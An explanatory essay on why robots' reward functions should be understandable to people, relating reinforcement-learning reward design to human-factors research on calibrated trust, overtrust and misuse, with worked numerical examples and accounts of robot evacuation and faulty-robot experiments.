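# Why robot reward functions should be understandable: calibrated trust, overtrust and undertrust

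## Reward functions and trust: the basic ideas

A reward function is a rule that gives a numerical score to the states a robot reaches or the actions it takes. Engineers use it to set what the robot should achieve and how it should trade off aims such as speed and safety. The robot's software then looks for the behaviour with the highest total score. Reward transparency is how well a person can understand the reward function and use it to predict what the robot will do.

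The case for reward transparency depends on trust. People who ride in a robot, work beside it or supervise it form expectations that shape how much they trust it. That trust influences whether they give it a task, monitor it, override it or leave it switched off. Someone with the wrong expectations may rely on an untrustworthy robot or give up on a trustworthy one. The argument draws on two fields that developed separately. It takes its vocabulary for a robot's aims from reinforcement learning and its vocabulary for trust from human factors, the study of how people work with machines.

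### States, actions, rewards and policies

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which an agent learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as it can. Barto's handbook article *Reinforcement Learning* describes this as a loop. At each time step, the agent receives a representation of its environment's current state and takes one of the actions available in that state. One step later, it receives a reward, a single real number, and enters a new state. For a self-driving car, the state might include its speed and lane and the positions of the cars around it, and the actions might be different amounts of steering and braking.

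A policy is the rule the robot uses to pick an action in each situation, while a reward function only scores the results. The two are easy to confuse because both concern what the robot does. In their textbook *Reinforcement Learning*, Sutton and Barto advise that a goal should specify what the designer wants to achieve and leave open how to achieve it.

Many robotics researchers write the reward as a weighted sum of features, which are measured quantities such as time taken or distance to the nearest obstacle. They multiply each feature by a weight that sets how much it counts, then add the results. *Enabling Robots to Communicate their Objectives* (Huang, Held and colleagues, 2017) uses the form R = θ·φ, where φ is the list of features and θ the list of weights.

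Their running example is a car that must change lanes quickly in order to turn right. It can speed up and merge in front of another car, or brake and merge behind it. Some invented numbers show how the weights determine the choice. Suppose the two features are the seconds the manoeuvre takes and the number of metres by which the gap to the other car falls short of 20. Merging in front takes 4 seconds and leaves a gap of 8 metres, a shortfall of 12. Merging behind takes 9 seconds and leaves the full 20 metres. With a weight of −1 on each second and −0.25 on each missing metre, merging in front scores −4 − 3 = −7 and merging behind scores −9, so the car merges in front. If the weight on missing metres is −1 instead, merging in front scores −16 and merging behind still scores −9, so the car brakes and merges behind. The choice switches when the weight on missing metres is about −0.42. Only the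 ratio of the weights matters here, since multiplying both by ten would not change the choice.

A drive consists of many steps, so Huang and colleagues score a whole trajectory by adding up its features over time. They apply a discount factor between 0 and 1, which makes early rewards count for more than late ones. With a factor of 0.9, for example, a reward of 10 five steps from now counts as 5.9. The robot takes the trajectory with the highest total among those possible in its environment. The same weights therefore produce different behaviour in different traffic, and a few weights can determine what the robot does in situations its designers never specified.

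Huang and colleagues point out that the weighted sum is fully general, because a feature may be as complicated as one likes. But complicated features can make the function harder to understand. A passenger can understand a weight on "seconds taken", but probably not one on some quantity deep inside a neural network. The researchers' method assumes that the person already knows which features are relevant, and they leave the question of how people and robots might agree on these features to future work. In their view, a user needs only a qualitative grasp of the trade-offs the robot makes and does not have to be able to write down the equation.

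### Where reward functions come from

In the simplest case an engineer chooses the features and sets the weights by hand. The alternative is to learn them from people. Inverse reinforcement learning is the standard name for inferring a reward function from observed behaviour: the algorithm watches someone act and searches for weights under which those actions would make sense. (People do something similar when they watch a robot and work out what it is after.)

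The people who teach a robot can also correct it while it moves. In one task from *Learning Human Objectives from Sequences of Physical Corrections* (2021), users pushed on two robot arms to steer them toward the correct goal region while trying to keep groceries inside a bag. In another, a simulated team of robots crossed a region under a reward function with four features: reaching the goal, keeping formation, avoiding a danger zone and keeping the route short. The algorithm had to infer from the corrections how much each feature mattered to the user.

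Learned weights are only estimates. *I Know What You Meant* (2020) describes tasks in which an obstacle kept users from demonstrating the behaviour they had in mind. A learner based on ordinary Bayesian inference took the flawed demonstrations as evidence of what users wanted, and so learned suboptimal behaviour. There is also usually no true answer to compare the estimate with. The experimenters in the physical-corrections study could not measure what their users privately preferred, so they assigned each user a reward function from a fixed set, explained its priorities and showed a trajectory that followed from it. Outside a laboratory, there is no assigned reward function to check the estimate against. Someone who understands a learned reward function knows what the robot is optimising, which may differ from what any person intended.

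Some robots have no reward function as an explicit object at all, for instance those that copy recorded movements or follow fixed rules.

### Aims and competence

A reward function defines what counts as success for the robot. Whether the robot succeeds depends on other things, such as its sensors, its model of the world, the quality of its policy and the state of its brakes. A car whose reward function gives heavy weight to keeping its distance may still hit a dark van that its cameras fail to detect at dusk. A passenger who knew the weights perfectly would have wrongly predicted a cautious merge. Another car may have superb perception and control but weights that favour speed, so it cuts into gaps that alarm everyone on board.

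So people have two kinds of expectation about a robot, one about what it is trying to do and one about what it is able to do. *A Review on Trust in Human-Robot Interaction* (Rezaei Khavas, 2021) describes a related division of trust into a performance side, on which people judge whether a robot is reliable and capable, and a moral side, on which they judge whether it is sincere and ethical. Automation researchers concentrated on performance because they thought machines have no motives and so cannot betray anyone. The two divisions match only loosely, since the weight a reward function gives to travel time is hardly a matter of sincerity, but the moral side does allow for the possibility that a capable machine could be working toward something its user does not want.

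Balfe, Sharples and Wilson (2018) describe definitions that divide trust differently. The first stage is an accurate mental model, which lets an operator understand and predict the system, and the second concerns the system's ability to do its tasks correctly. But predicting a system requires understanding both its aims and its competence, so the passenger in the car that misses the van had only half of a good mental model.

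### Trust and reliance

Robot researchers most often borrow their definition of trust from *Trust in automation* (Lee and See, 2004), a review of work on trust between people, within organisations and between people and machines. The review defines trust as the attitude that an agent, either a machine or another person, will help someone achieve their goals in a situation of uncertainty and vulnerability. The goals are the trusting person's own, so a robot that excels at something its user never wanted gives that user no grounds for trust. Trust is unnecessary when nothing is uncertain and nobody stands to lose anything.

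Defining trust as an attitude clears up a confusion in earlier work, which had variously defined it as an expectation, a willingness to act and an act. Mayer, Davis and Schoorman (1995) define trust as a willingness to be vulnerable to another party's actions, which Lee and See describe as the most widely used definition. Lee and See adopt a framework from social psychology in which beliefs shape attitudes, attitudes shape intentions, and intentions lead to behaviour when circumstances allow. In this framework, trust is an attitude, and reliance, which is what a person does with the robot, is a behaviour.

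Distinguishing trust from reliance matters because other factors also affect whether people use a system. An operator may trust an automatic controller and intend to use it, yet have no time to switch it on, or find that setting it up takes more effort than it saves. Lee and See report that operators with low trust in a system and high self-confidence tend to take manual control, while those with low self-confidence tend to use the automatic controller. A researcher who treated every manual override as a sign of low trust would therefore misjudge some operators.

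Israelsen (2017), in *I can assure you [...] that it's going to be all right*, gives the example of an unmanned ground vehicle that tries to leave a road network while a pursuer hunts it. A human operator with no detailed knowledge of the vehicle's workings can approve or reject its plan, feed it information, or shift its decision-making between "aggressive" and "conservative". Those actions are the trust-related behaviour, while the trust itself is the operator's willingness to depend on the vehicle when, say, it carries a valuable payload. Israelsen's wording is closer to Mayer's than to Lee and See's, which shows that usage remains unsettled, but he makes the same distinction between what the operator feels and what the operator does.

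A third term, trustworthiness, describes the machine. Peters and Visser (2023), in *The Importance of Distrust in AI*, define it as the property of a system that justifies placing trust in it. Trust does not always match trustworthiness, since some people will not trust even the most trustworthy system, and people often trust systems that do not deserve it.

These distinctions affect how experiments should be interpreted. Most studies of human-robot trust measure it with a questionnaire, usually given at the end. Rezaei Khavas notes that people may report more trust in a robot than they would act on when facing real risk. Recording behaviour avoids this problem, but the researcher must then decide which actions count as trusting. *Trust Considerations for Explainable Robots* (Sanneman and Shah, 2020) recommends using a trust scale together with a behavioural measure such as reliance.

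### Use, misuse, disuse and abuse

The standard terms for good and bad reliance on automation come from *Humans and Automation* (Parasuraman and Riley, 1997). Use means operators voluntarily turning automation on or off. Misuse is overreliance, which can lead to monitoring failures or biased decisions. Disuse is neglecting or underusing automation, and they name false alarms as a common cause. A passenger who stops watching the road in a car that needs supervision is misusing it. Grabbing the wheel at every merge the car would have handled well is disuse, even though the software is running.

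Parasuraman and Riley use "abuse" to mean designers automating functions, and managers deploying the automation, without due regard for the consequences for human performance. The term is the one most likely to mislead, because readers may think it means users mistreating a machine. In such cases, the operator is left with whatever the machine doesn't do. For example, a company might automate all of a job except the tedious watching, then expect one person to watch perfectly for eight hours. Abuse in this sense can lead to misuse and disuse, so when a person relies too much or too little on a robot, the cause may lie with whoever arranged the work.

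*A Framework of Automation Use* (Dzindolet, Dawe and colleagues, 2001), a report for the US Army Research Laboratory, cites findings that operators often underuse automated aids and often rely on them too much. A remedy that only increases trust would therefore help some users and harm others.

### Performance, process and purpose

Lee and See describe three kinds of information on which people can base their trust in a machine. Performance is what the automation does: its record, reliability and ability to achieve the operator's goals. Process is how it operates, meaning whether its algorithms suit the situation. Purpose is why its designers developed it, and whether people are using it within the range the designers intended. These correspond to ability, integrity and benevolence in research on trust between people.

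Purpose is the hardest basis of trust to apply to machines. Between people, it rests on loyalty, goodwill and shared values, but automation has no intentions of its own. Lee and See argue that designers made the machine for some end, so it "embodies the intentionality of the designers". In a robot that optimises a reward function, the designers express that intention numerically in the function. Knowing the function therefore mainly helps a person judge the robot's purpose, that is, whether it is working toward what they want and making trade-offs they would accept.

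That step is an inference, since Lee and See do not discuss reward functions, and the match is imperfect. The reward function is also part of how the robot makes decisions, so knowing it reveals something about process. A reward function learned from demonstrations reflects the demonstrator's intentions and mistakes. Reward functions reveal least about performance, because a list of weights does not show how often the robot achieves what the weights favour.

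An explanation of a robot's purpose can easily become a statement about its competence. Sanneman and Shah imagine a manufacturing robot that explains itself to a co-worker. Under purpose, it says that it can lift and move parts of up to 10 kg but cannot sense whether a person is in its workspace. Under process, it says that it follows pre-programmed schedules, and under performance, that it places items correctly 90% of the time. All of this would be useful to the co-worker, but the purpose statement describes what the robot can and cannot do, and none of the three explains how it would weigh one goal against another. A statement drawn from its reward function might be that it will accept a delay of up to a minute to avoid swinging a part within a metre of a person. For this particular robot, such a statement would be worthless because it cannot sense people.

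People use what they know about a machine to infer what they don't. An operator who sees it perform well may draw conclusions about its algorithms, and one who knows its purpose may estimate how well it will perform. Lee and See think designs that support such inferences should make trust more appropriate. They cite research on close relationships in which trust based on understanding the other person's motives was less fragile than trust based on reliability alone. This supports showing people a robot's aims, but an experiment by Muir and Moray, which Lee and See also report, suggests a risk. Operators who had read a description of an automation's purpose trusted it highly from the start because of that description, when they could have had little experience of its performance. A clear and appealing account of a robot's aims might likewise lead people to trust it more than its demonstrated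 competence justifies.

### Calibrated trust

Lee and See advise designers to aim for "appropriate trust not greater trust". Calibration is the match between a person's trust and what the automation can do. Trust that exceeds the automation's capabilities is overtrust, which may lead to misuse, and trust that falls short of them is undertrust, which may lead to disuse. Lee and See call undertrust "distrust", but that word has since acquired another sense. Peters and Visser cite evidence that trust and distrust are separate dimensions, so a person could have a lot of both at once.

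A simple calculation shows how poor calibration can leave users worse off. Suppose a user gains 1 when a robot does a job properly, loses 9 when it fails, and gets 0 by not using it. If the chance of success is p, relying on the robot is worth p − 9(1 − p) on average, or 10p − 9, which is positive only when p exceeds 0.9. A user who believes the chance is 0.95 when it is really 0.70 expects to gain 0.5 per use, so she relies on the robot and loses 2.0 per use on average. Another user, who believes the chance is 0.80 when it is really 0.97, expects to lose 1.0 per use, so he doesn't use the robot and misses an average gain of 0.70 each time.

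Whether an error crosses the threshold matters more here than its size. Someone who believes the robot succeeds with probability 0.91 loses nothing if the truth is 0.99, because relying on it is still the right choice. If the truth is 0.89, the error shrinks from 0.08 to 0.02, but relying becomes the wrong choice, with a small expected loss of 0.1 per use. The threshold also moves with the stakes. If a failure meant a loss of 99 instead of 9, relying would be worthwhile only above 0.99, so the same robot with the same record could merit reliance in an empty car park but not outside a school. Real trust involves more than estimating a probability. Lee and See stress that people feel trust as well as think about it, and that feeling has the stronger influence.

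A user's trust can be right on average and still lead her to use a robot at the wrong times. Sanneman and Shah describe a semi-autonomous vehicle that has trained mostly on motorways and so drives better there than in cities. If its success rates are those from the calculation, 0.97 on motorways and 0.70 in town, the average for a user who makes half her trips in each is 0.835. If she expects that rate on every trip, her trust is perfectly calibrated on average, but she never uses the vehicle, even on motorways. If nine in ten of her trips are on motorways, the average rises to 0.943. She then uses the vehicle everywhere, and loses 2.0 on average each time she takes it into town.

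| What the user does | Average gain per trip, half on motorways | Average gain per trip, nine in ten on motorways |
|---|---|---|
| Relies on the vehicle everywhere | −0.65 | 0.43 |
| Never relies on it | 0 | 0 |
| Relies on it on motorways only | 0.35 | 0.63 |

Lee and See have three terms for what the motorway-only user gets right. Resolution is how finely a person's trust distinguishes levels of capability. When it is poor, large differences in what the machine can do produce only small differences in trust. Functional specificity means that trust attaches to particular functions or modes instead of the whole system. Temporal specificity means that trust follows moment-to-moment changes in capability, including those that come with new surroundings. An overall figure is still somewhat useful, because nobody can try a vehicle in every setting. Sanneman and Shah suggest that a global number,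 such as miles between failures, gives users a starting point for places they have not yet been.

How much a user would gain from knowing this vehicle's reward function depends on why the vehicle fails in town. If its cameras miss cyclists, she could learn every weight and still estimate 0.95, because the problem is the vehicle's competence. But if it sees cyclists and weights saving time so heavily that it passes closer to them than she would accept, the weights would show her the problem before her first trip into town.

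## Why knowing a robot's reward function helps people predict it

The main argument for reward transparency, which Huang and colleagues set out most fully, relies on a robot's reward function staying the same across situations. For example, a vehicle that passes too close to cyclists in town has the same reward weights on the motorway, where it meets no cyclists. A user who had only watched it on the motorway could foresee the close passes if she knew those weights.

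### From objective to prediction

The argument assumes that most robots act to maximise the total reward they expect. A robot's reward function stays the same as its situation changes from one street or corridor to the next, so a person who understands the function can work out what the robot will do in a situation she has never seen it handle. Someone who has only memorised the robot's past actions has to guess which earlier situation the new one most resembles.

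Huang and colleagues care about prediction because people who can predict a robot's behavior are more comfortable around it and can coordinate with it more easily. *Teaching Robot Policies to Humans Using Erroneous Examples* (Narayan, 2025) describes assembly robots that stop whenever a person enters their workspace. Workers who can anticipate the robots' movements cause fewer stops. *Reasoning about Counterfactuals to Improve Human Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Lee, Admoni and Simmons, 2022) mentions the owner of a robot vacuum cleaner who wants to know how much clutter will make it avoid part of the floor.

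A user can predict the robot with only a qualitative grasp of the trade-offs, without reading the equation. Huang and colleagues add that she may have this grasp without being able to describe it, or even to assign the correct reward to a particular action.

### A delivery robot in a lobby

An invented example shows how much someone can predict from a qualitative understanding of a reward function. A delivery robot loses 1 point for every second a trip takes and another w points for every second it spends close to a person. The direct route across a lobby takes 20 seconds, 5 of them close to people. A detour takes 35 seconds and passes nobody. The direct route therefore scores −20 − 5w and the detour scores −35.

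A robot with w = 2 takes the direct route, which scores −30, but one with w = 4 takes the detour because the direct route scores −40. The choice switches at w = 3. When the lobby is empty, the direct route scores −20 whatever w is, so both robots take it.

Now suppose building work lengthens the detour to 60 seconds. The robot with w = 4 goes through the crowd, because −40 is better than −60.

| Situation | Direct route, w = 2 | Direct route, w = 4 | Detour | What the robots do |
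|---|---|---|---|---|
| Empty lobby, 35-second detour | −20 | −20 | −35 | Both go direct |
| People in lobby, 35-second detour | −30 | −40 | −35 | w = 2 goes direct, w = 4 detours |
| People in lobby, 60-second detour | −30 | −40 | −60 | Both go direct |

A user who had watched the w = 4 robot take the 35-second detour every day might mistake a trade-off for a fixed rule and conclude that it always avoids people. She would be surprised to see it drive into the crowd, and might be standing in its way. She might also suspect a fault, although the robot is still following the same reward function.

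She would have avoided the mistake if she had known that the robot accepts up to four seconds of delay to avoid one second close to a person. Anyone who knows this can fill in the w = 4 column without seeing the formula. A vaguer description, such as "it will go somewhat out of its way to avoid people", would have prepared her for the 60-second case, but she could not have used it to predict that the robot goes direct when the detour takes 42 seconds (−40 is slightly better than −42). A qualitative understanding therefore works well when one option is much better than the other, but predicting close calls requires some idea of the amounts.

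### How people read aims from actions

Users rarely receive such a sentence. Huang and colleagues still expect them to form an idea of the reward function by watching the robot, and cite two works from cognitive psychology in support.

One is by Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum (2009), who in *Action understanding as inverse planning* propose that people assume an agent will take a fairly efficient route to its goal, and then reason backwards from the route to the goal. They express this with Bayes' rule:

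P(goal | actions, environment) ∝ P(actions | goal, environment) × P(goal | environment)

The first factor on the right is the probability that an approximately rational agent with that goal would act this way. The second is how plausible the goal seemed beforehand. The person is making the same inference that an algorithm makes in inverse reinforcement learning.

In the first experiment, 16 people watched a small circle move through a maze with three marked destinations and rated how likely it was to be heading for each. A wall stood in the way, and in some mazes it had a gap that gave a shortcut to destination B. When the circle went round the wall instead of through the gap, participants rated B as less likely than when it took the same path round a solid wall. They were comparing what the circle did with what it would have done if it had wanted to reach B.

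In another of their experiments, which is closer to the problem of predicting a robot, 23 people saw up to four routes that the same agent had taken, then were asked which of two routes it would take from a new starting point. In some conditions, the earlier routes had all bent through one spot for no visible reason. Participants inferred that the agent meant to visit that spot and predicted that it would go out of its way to do so again. A model that inferred such intermediate goals had a correlation of 0.96 with participants' ratings. The correlation was −0.03 for a model that allowed only a single final destination, and 0.54 for an extended version of a simple rule based on the agent's latest heading.

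These results are good evidence that people apply an inferred goal to new situations, and the argument depends on this. They are weaker evidence that people predict robots correctly, because the correlations compare human judgements with a model of human judgement. The mazes were also simple, and the experimenters told participants that the circle was an intelligent alien, whereas someone who meets a robot must decide whether to treat it as having goals. However, Baker and colleagues cite studies in which infants aged six to twelve months expected even moving two-dimensional shapes to pursue goals efficiently, so people can reason this way about agents that do not look human.

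A trade-off is harder to infer than a destination. *The Naïve Utility Calculus* (Jara-Ettinger, Gweon and colleagues, 2016), which Huang and colleagues also cite, argues that from early childhood people assume that others weigh expected rewards against costs and choose the plan with the best balance. In one experiment, five-year-olds saw a puppet choose crackers over cookies when both were equally far away, and cookies over crackers when the cookies were closer. Although the puppet had chosen each treat once, the children said it preferred crackers. They had allowed for the extra distance to the crackers, much as someone watching the delivery robot must allow for the length of the detour.

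In another experiment, the children learned that one puppet liked crackers more than cookies and that a second liked both equally. The cookies sat on a low box and the crackers on a high one, and both puppets took cookies. When asked which puppet could not climb, the children picked the one that preferred crackers. They could work this out only because they knew what it wanted. Similarly, a robot that takes the long way round a crowd may have a high weight on keeping its distance from people, or it may be unable to steer through narrow gaps. A user who knows its weights can better tell which.

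Jara-Ettinger and colleagues stress that they are describing people's intuitive theory of behaviour, not how people actually behave. Utility theory fails to predict many real economic choices, so a robot that maximises an explicit reward function may fit the intuitive theory better than a person does.

### What watching a robot leaves open

Baker and colleagues call inferring aims from actions "ill-posed", because many aims could explain the same actions and the observer needs strong prior assumptions to choose between them. The empty lobby is an extreme case, where a user could watch a thousand crossings without learning anything about w, since every robot with a w of zero or more would make the same trips.

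Huang and colleagues give a similar example from driving. On a motorway with no other cars nearby, a self-driving car keeps to its lane at the speed limit whether its reward function gives more weight to efficiency or to distance from other cars. They simulated 21,216 motorway situations, each with one other vehicle, and in most of them the car could reach its goal without interacting with that vehicle. Situations that reveal the car's priorities may be just as rare in ordinary use, because engineers and road planners try to keep vehicles out of conflict. A user can therefore grow more confident as she gets used to the car without learning more about its priorities.

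Even an informative action only narrows the range of possible weights. If the delivery robot takes the 35-second detour around people, w must be at least 3, but this action sets no upper limit. If the robot skips the 60-second detour, w is at most 8, and skipping a 45-second detour would lower that limit to 5. Lee and colleagues use a general version of this method. For each demonstration, they compute the set of reward functions under which the robot's behaviour would have been the best available, and each new demonstration removes part of the set.

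The paper's example is a delivery robot that crosses muddy ground. It takes two extra steps to avoid a patch of mud, so an observer learns that its reward function penalizes mud. She may then expect it to take four extra steps to avoid a larger patch. But the penalty for mud is only as large as the penalty for three steps, so the robot drives through. The first detour gave her a lower limit on the penalty for mud, but she also needed an upper limit to predict what the robot would do.

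The most informative actions are those that a robot with different priorities would not have taken. Jara-Ettinger and colleagues point out that an action that takes little effort is weak evidence of how much someone values the result, while one that takes a lot of effort shows that they value it highly. A refusal is more informative when the action would have taken little effort. If the delivery robot refuses a 25-second detour, which adds only 5 seconds, then w is at most 1. If it refuses a ten-minute detour, w could be anything up to 116.

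All these calculations assume that the observer knows the alternatives. A visitor who sees the robot cross the crowded lobby, but does not know about a side corridor, cannot tell whether the robot chose a route that disturbs people or had no other way through. Lee and colleagues argue that people consider only a few alternatives when they explain an action, and that which ones they consider depends on what they already believe about the robot. Two people who watch the same trip may therefore learn different things from it.

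Limited perception also makes a reward function harder to infer. Huang and colleagues simulated an ideal observer who could check whether each of a car's trajectories was exactly optimal under every candidate reward function. Even a random set of drives let this observer eliminate every wrong candidate, because small differences in the trajectories revealed the reward function's weights. Simulated observers who could not make such fine distinctions learned very little from the same drives. Real passengers are more like these less precise observers. They can't tell the best trajectory for one set of weights from a nearly identical one, so a reward function that an ideal observer could infer can remain unknown to them.

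People fill these gaps with assumptions, often drawn from themselves. Jara-Ettinger and colleagues suggest that we may wrongly assume other people's costs are like our own. In *Improving Human-Robot Teaching by Quantifying and Reducing Mental Model Mismatch*, Richter, Wersing and Vollmer (2025) describe how people who teach robots tend to project their own experience onto the machine. Their paper is about beliefs on how a robot learns, but people could easily do the same with beliefs about its aims. A user who hates brushing past strangers may assume that the delivery robot's reward function puts a high weight on avoiding them, and watching the robot in an empty lobby will not correct that assumption.

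### Statistics, observation and the reward function

Companies often describe robots with summary statistics, such as average delivery time or the number of incidents per thousand trips. These figures depend on where the robot has worked as well as on its reward function. Suppose that in one building, nine deliveries in ten cross an empty lobby, and on the tenth the robot encounters people it can avoid by taking a 35-second detour. The w = 4 robot spends no time close to people there, while the w = 2 robot averages half a second per delivery. In a second building with the same traffic but 60-second detours, both robots average half a second. A robot's average can therefore change from one building to another, and it can match that of a robot with different priorities.

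Four hypothetical users want to know what the w = 4 robot will do when it meets people and the detour takes 60 seconds.

| What the user has | What it shows about w | Her prediction |
|---|---|---|
| A record of 1,000 deliveries in the first building, with no time close to people | Very little, unless she also knows the traffic and the routes | Probably a detour, which is wrong |
| Many sightings in an empty lobby | Nothing | A guess |
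| One sighting of the 35-second detour around people | At least 3 | Uncertain, since a robot with w above 8 would detour |
| The reward function | Exactly 4 | The direct route, which is right |

The ranking changes when people judge the robot's competence, because the value of w is not evidence that its sensors and brakes work. A record of 1,000 deliveries without a collision is evidence that they work in that building, and so is seeing the robot stop for a child who runs out.

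Narayan's user study offers some direct support for the claim that thinking in terms of rewards helps prediction. Participants learned how two simulated robots behaved on small grids. One was a taxi that delivered a package while balancing the length of its route against mud and recharging stations. Narayan replaced the mud and stations with coloured shapes so that participants could not rely on their knowledge of real mud, then tested whether they could predict the robots' routes in unfamiliar layouts. Participants whose reasoning resembled inverse reinforcement learning made the best predictions. Since Narayan sorted participants by how they reasoned rather than assigning them a way of reasoning, the result may partly reflect a tendency for people who are good at puzzles to reason this way. It still gives the argument some support, because participants who used other strategies could have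 done just as well.

### What the argument takes for granted

To predict the robot from its weights, a person must understand the features as the robot measures them. Huang and colleagues assume that she does, and Lee and colleagues assume that the learner knows everything about the task except the weights. But suppose that the delivery robot's software counts a person as close within 1 metre, while the user counts anyone within 3 metres as close. The direct route passes a group of people at a distance of 2 metres for 5 seconds. The user knows that w is 4, so she scores the route at −40 and expects the detour. The robot scores it at −20 and goes direct, so her prediction is wrong even though she knew the weight. Another user who tried to infer the weight from this trip would conclude that w was below 3.

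A feature the user doesn't know about can mislead her just as badly. The robot in Lee and colleagues' example also earns points for recharging its battery. Someone who had never noticed the recharging station might see the robot take a longer route past it and conclude that the robot was avoiding the mud.

The robot must also plan well enough to find the behaviour that its reward function favours. If the w = 4 robot's map leaves out the side corridor, it will drive through the crowd and look exactly like a robot with w = 2. Learned policies can depart from their rewards in less obvious ways. Baker and colleagues' model allows for some imperfect planning through a setting for how reliably the agent picks the best action, so an observer can attribute an odd turn to error instead of inventing a purpose for it. But when observers allow for error, each action gives them less evidence about the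 agent's goal. In one experiment, Baker and colleagues told participants that scientists were unsure how the aliens decided where to go. Participants' judgements then fitted a model of a more erratic agent, and each movement changed their minds less, although this may be partly because the task was also harder. Users who expect a robot to make planning errors will likewise need more evidence before they decide what it is trying to do.

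Finally, the person has to do some planning herself. Knowing that w is 4 does not help her if she does not know how long the detour takes. Even with all the facts, she may find the calculation too hard. Lee and colleagues doubt that people can easily derive a robot's best behaviour from a numerical reward function, especially one that has many features or includes one that is hard to define, such as how aggressively a car drives. Comparing −40 with −60 is easy, but the simulated car that Huang and colleagues studied had a reward function with five features and could follow countless paths through the same gap in traffic, so its passengers could at best predict the kind of manoeuvre it would choose. That is enough for many purposes, since a passenger who expects the car to brake and merge behind does not need to know exactly how hard it will brake.

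## How overtrust leads to misuse

People who expect too much of a robot tend to watch and question it less. This does no harm while the robot works well, and they have no reason to change. But when the robot reaches a situation it handles badly, nobody is ready to step in. *Modeling Trust in Human-Robot Interaction* (Rezaei Khavas, Ahmadzadeh and Robinette, 2020) gives the example of a person who accepts without question every result a robot presents.

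*Investigating Human-Robot Overtrust During Crises* (Holbrook, Holman and colleagues, 2023) defined overtrust as underestimating the chance that a robot's recommendation is faulty, the harm that could follow from it, or both. Misjudging the harm can be just as serious, because a robot needs to be more reliable when the stakes are higher. A user who knows exactly how often her robot fails can still rely on it too much if she underestimates how much harm a failure would do.

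### How inflated expectations form

*Effective Robot Evacuation Strategies in Emergencies* (2020) cites findings that politeness, speech and human-like faces tend to raise people's trust in robots, and that people tend to trust automated systems they have never used. A robot with a friendly voice may still have a poor map or bad brakes, so people who trust it because of its voice can easily trust it more than its competence warrants.

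Others come from what people think a device is for. In *Overtrust of Pediatric Health-Care Robots*, Borenstein, Wagner and Howard (2018) surveyed parents about robots that help treat children. According to Wagner's summary in *Exploring Human-Robot Trust during Emergency Evacuations*, the children had mobility disorders and were nine years old on average, and the parents answered questions about exoskeletons, which are powered frames worn on the body. 55% of the parents expected their child to climb, jump or run with the device. Whether they expected too much depends on the exoskeleton, but a device that helps a child walk may be unsafe for jumping.

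People also expect more of a system after using it without trouble, often more than they should. Suppose a driver thinks her car's automation is equally likely to be one of two kinds. The first requires her to intervene once every 5,000 miles on average, and the second once every million. After 1,000 miles without trouble, the chance that she has the safer kind has risen only from 50% to 55%, because the first kind would complete those miles without trouble 82% of the time and the second 99.9% of the time. She may already feel, however, that the car has been shown to be reliable. It takes 10,000 uneventful miles to raise the chance to 88%, assuming the roads she drove were as difficult as the ones ahead.

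### The emergency-evacuation experiment

*Overtrust of Robots in Emergency Evacuation Scenarios* (Robinette, Li and colleagues, 2016) reports the best-known experiment on overtrust in robots. The experiment tested whether people would follow a robot in a fire after it had just guided them badly.

In Georgia Tech's *In Emergencies, Should You Trust a Robot?* (2016), each participant followed a robot with the words "Emergency Guide Robot" on its side to a conference room. A hidden researcher controlled the robot. It took 13 of the 26 participants there by an efficient route and the other 13 by a roundabout one, entering the wrong room and circling twice before finding the conference room. The participants, who did not know that the study involved an emergency, then closed the door, filled in a survey and read a magazine article.

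Meanwhile, the researchers filled the hallway with artificial smoke, which set off an alarm. When the participants opened the door, they saw the smoke and the robot, now lit with red LEDs and pointing with white arms to an exit at the back of the building. All 26 followed the robot instead of leaving through the doorway they had come in by, which had exit signs.

The researchers then tested worse robot failures on 16 more people. In one variation, the robot stopped moving on the way to the conference room, and an experimenter told participants it had broken down. In another, with six participants, the robot pointed to a dark room partly blocked by furniture. Gizmodo Australia reports that two squeezed past a couch into the room, two stood beside the robot until the researchers fetched them, and two left by the emergency exit. All six said afterwards they would not trust the robot again. Robinette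 told R&D World that only three of all 42 participants left by the marked exit.

The participants may have overestimated the robot's competence. Wagner, one of the researchers, told Georgia Tech that people seem to believe that robots "know more about the world than they really do". The paper, as quoted in The Christian Science Monitor's *Why do people trust robot rescuers more than humans?*, described as concerning that participants seemed "willing to believe in the stated purpose of the robot" after seeing it perform badly. Similarly, in Muir and Moray's experiment, a description of an automation's purpose led operators to trust it from the start.

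Knowing the robot's reward function, if it had one, would probably have made matters worse. If the function gave a large reward for getting a person out of the building and a small penalty for every second taken, the robot's goal would have matched the participants' own, and those who learned this would have had one more reason to follow it. But they needed to know whether the robot had an accurate map and could tell where the fire was.

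Participants may also have had good reason to follow the robot. Gizmodo Australia points out that they may have thought it was programmed to choose the best exit, for instance because the fire was close to the door they had come in by. A robot that is bad at finding a meeting room could still have a working link to the building's fire sensors. This argument is weaker for the dark room, where participants could see that the robot was not pointing to an exit.

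Some participants may never have compared the two routes. According to Wagner's summary, few people noticed the exit sign and most concentrated on the robot. Someone who doesn't notice the other route can follow a robot without having a high opinion of it. A brighter exit sign might help such a person more than an accurate account of the robot's abilities.

### Odd requests from a faulty robot

A year earlier, Salem, Lakatos and colleagues had also found that people went along with a robot they had seen fail. In *Would You Trust a (Faulty) Robot?* (2015), a home companion robot behaved either correctly or faultily in front of participants, then made unusual requests. According to *Piggybacking Robots* (Booth, Tompkin and colleagues, 2017), these included throwing away someone's private letters and pouring orange juice into a flower pot.

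Participants who saw the faulty version rated the robot as less reliable and less trustworthy, but the faults had little effect on whether they did what it asked. The type of request mattered more, and participants were less willing to do things they could not undo. They seem to have considered what would happen if the robot was wrong, which is the second half of Holbrook and colleagues' definition.

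The requests tested participants' beliefs about both the robot's competence and its aims. A participant who poured the juice may have thought that the robot had a good reason she didn't know about, or that it had malfunctioned but the plant didn't matter much. Only the first is overtrust. A reward function could help her tell a good reason from a malfunction. If nothing in it rewarded putting juice on plants, she would know that the request came from a fault. But she would have to see the actual function and be sure that the robot was following it, and a faulty robot may not be.

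### Did people trust the robot or the experimenters?

Participants in a laboratory know that researchers have planned the events. They may follow a robot because they assume the researchers want them to, or because they are confident that no university would put them in a real fire. On this view, participants in the evacuation study trusted the experimenters, and the study is weak evidence about trust in robots.

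Some evidence supports this objection. In Wagner's summary, participants gave the emergency low scores for realism, although their answers showed a noticeable change in confusion. According to Georgia Tech, the researchers suggested that the robot may have become an "authority figure" under time pressure. In a university building, that authority would be hard to separate from that of the people running the study.

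The variation with the broken robot is harder to explain this way. An experimenter had said that the robot had broken down, so participants who believed the experimenter had a reason to ignore the robot. They could still have taken its return as a sign that someone had repaired it.

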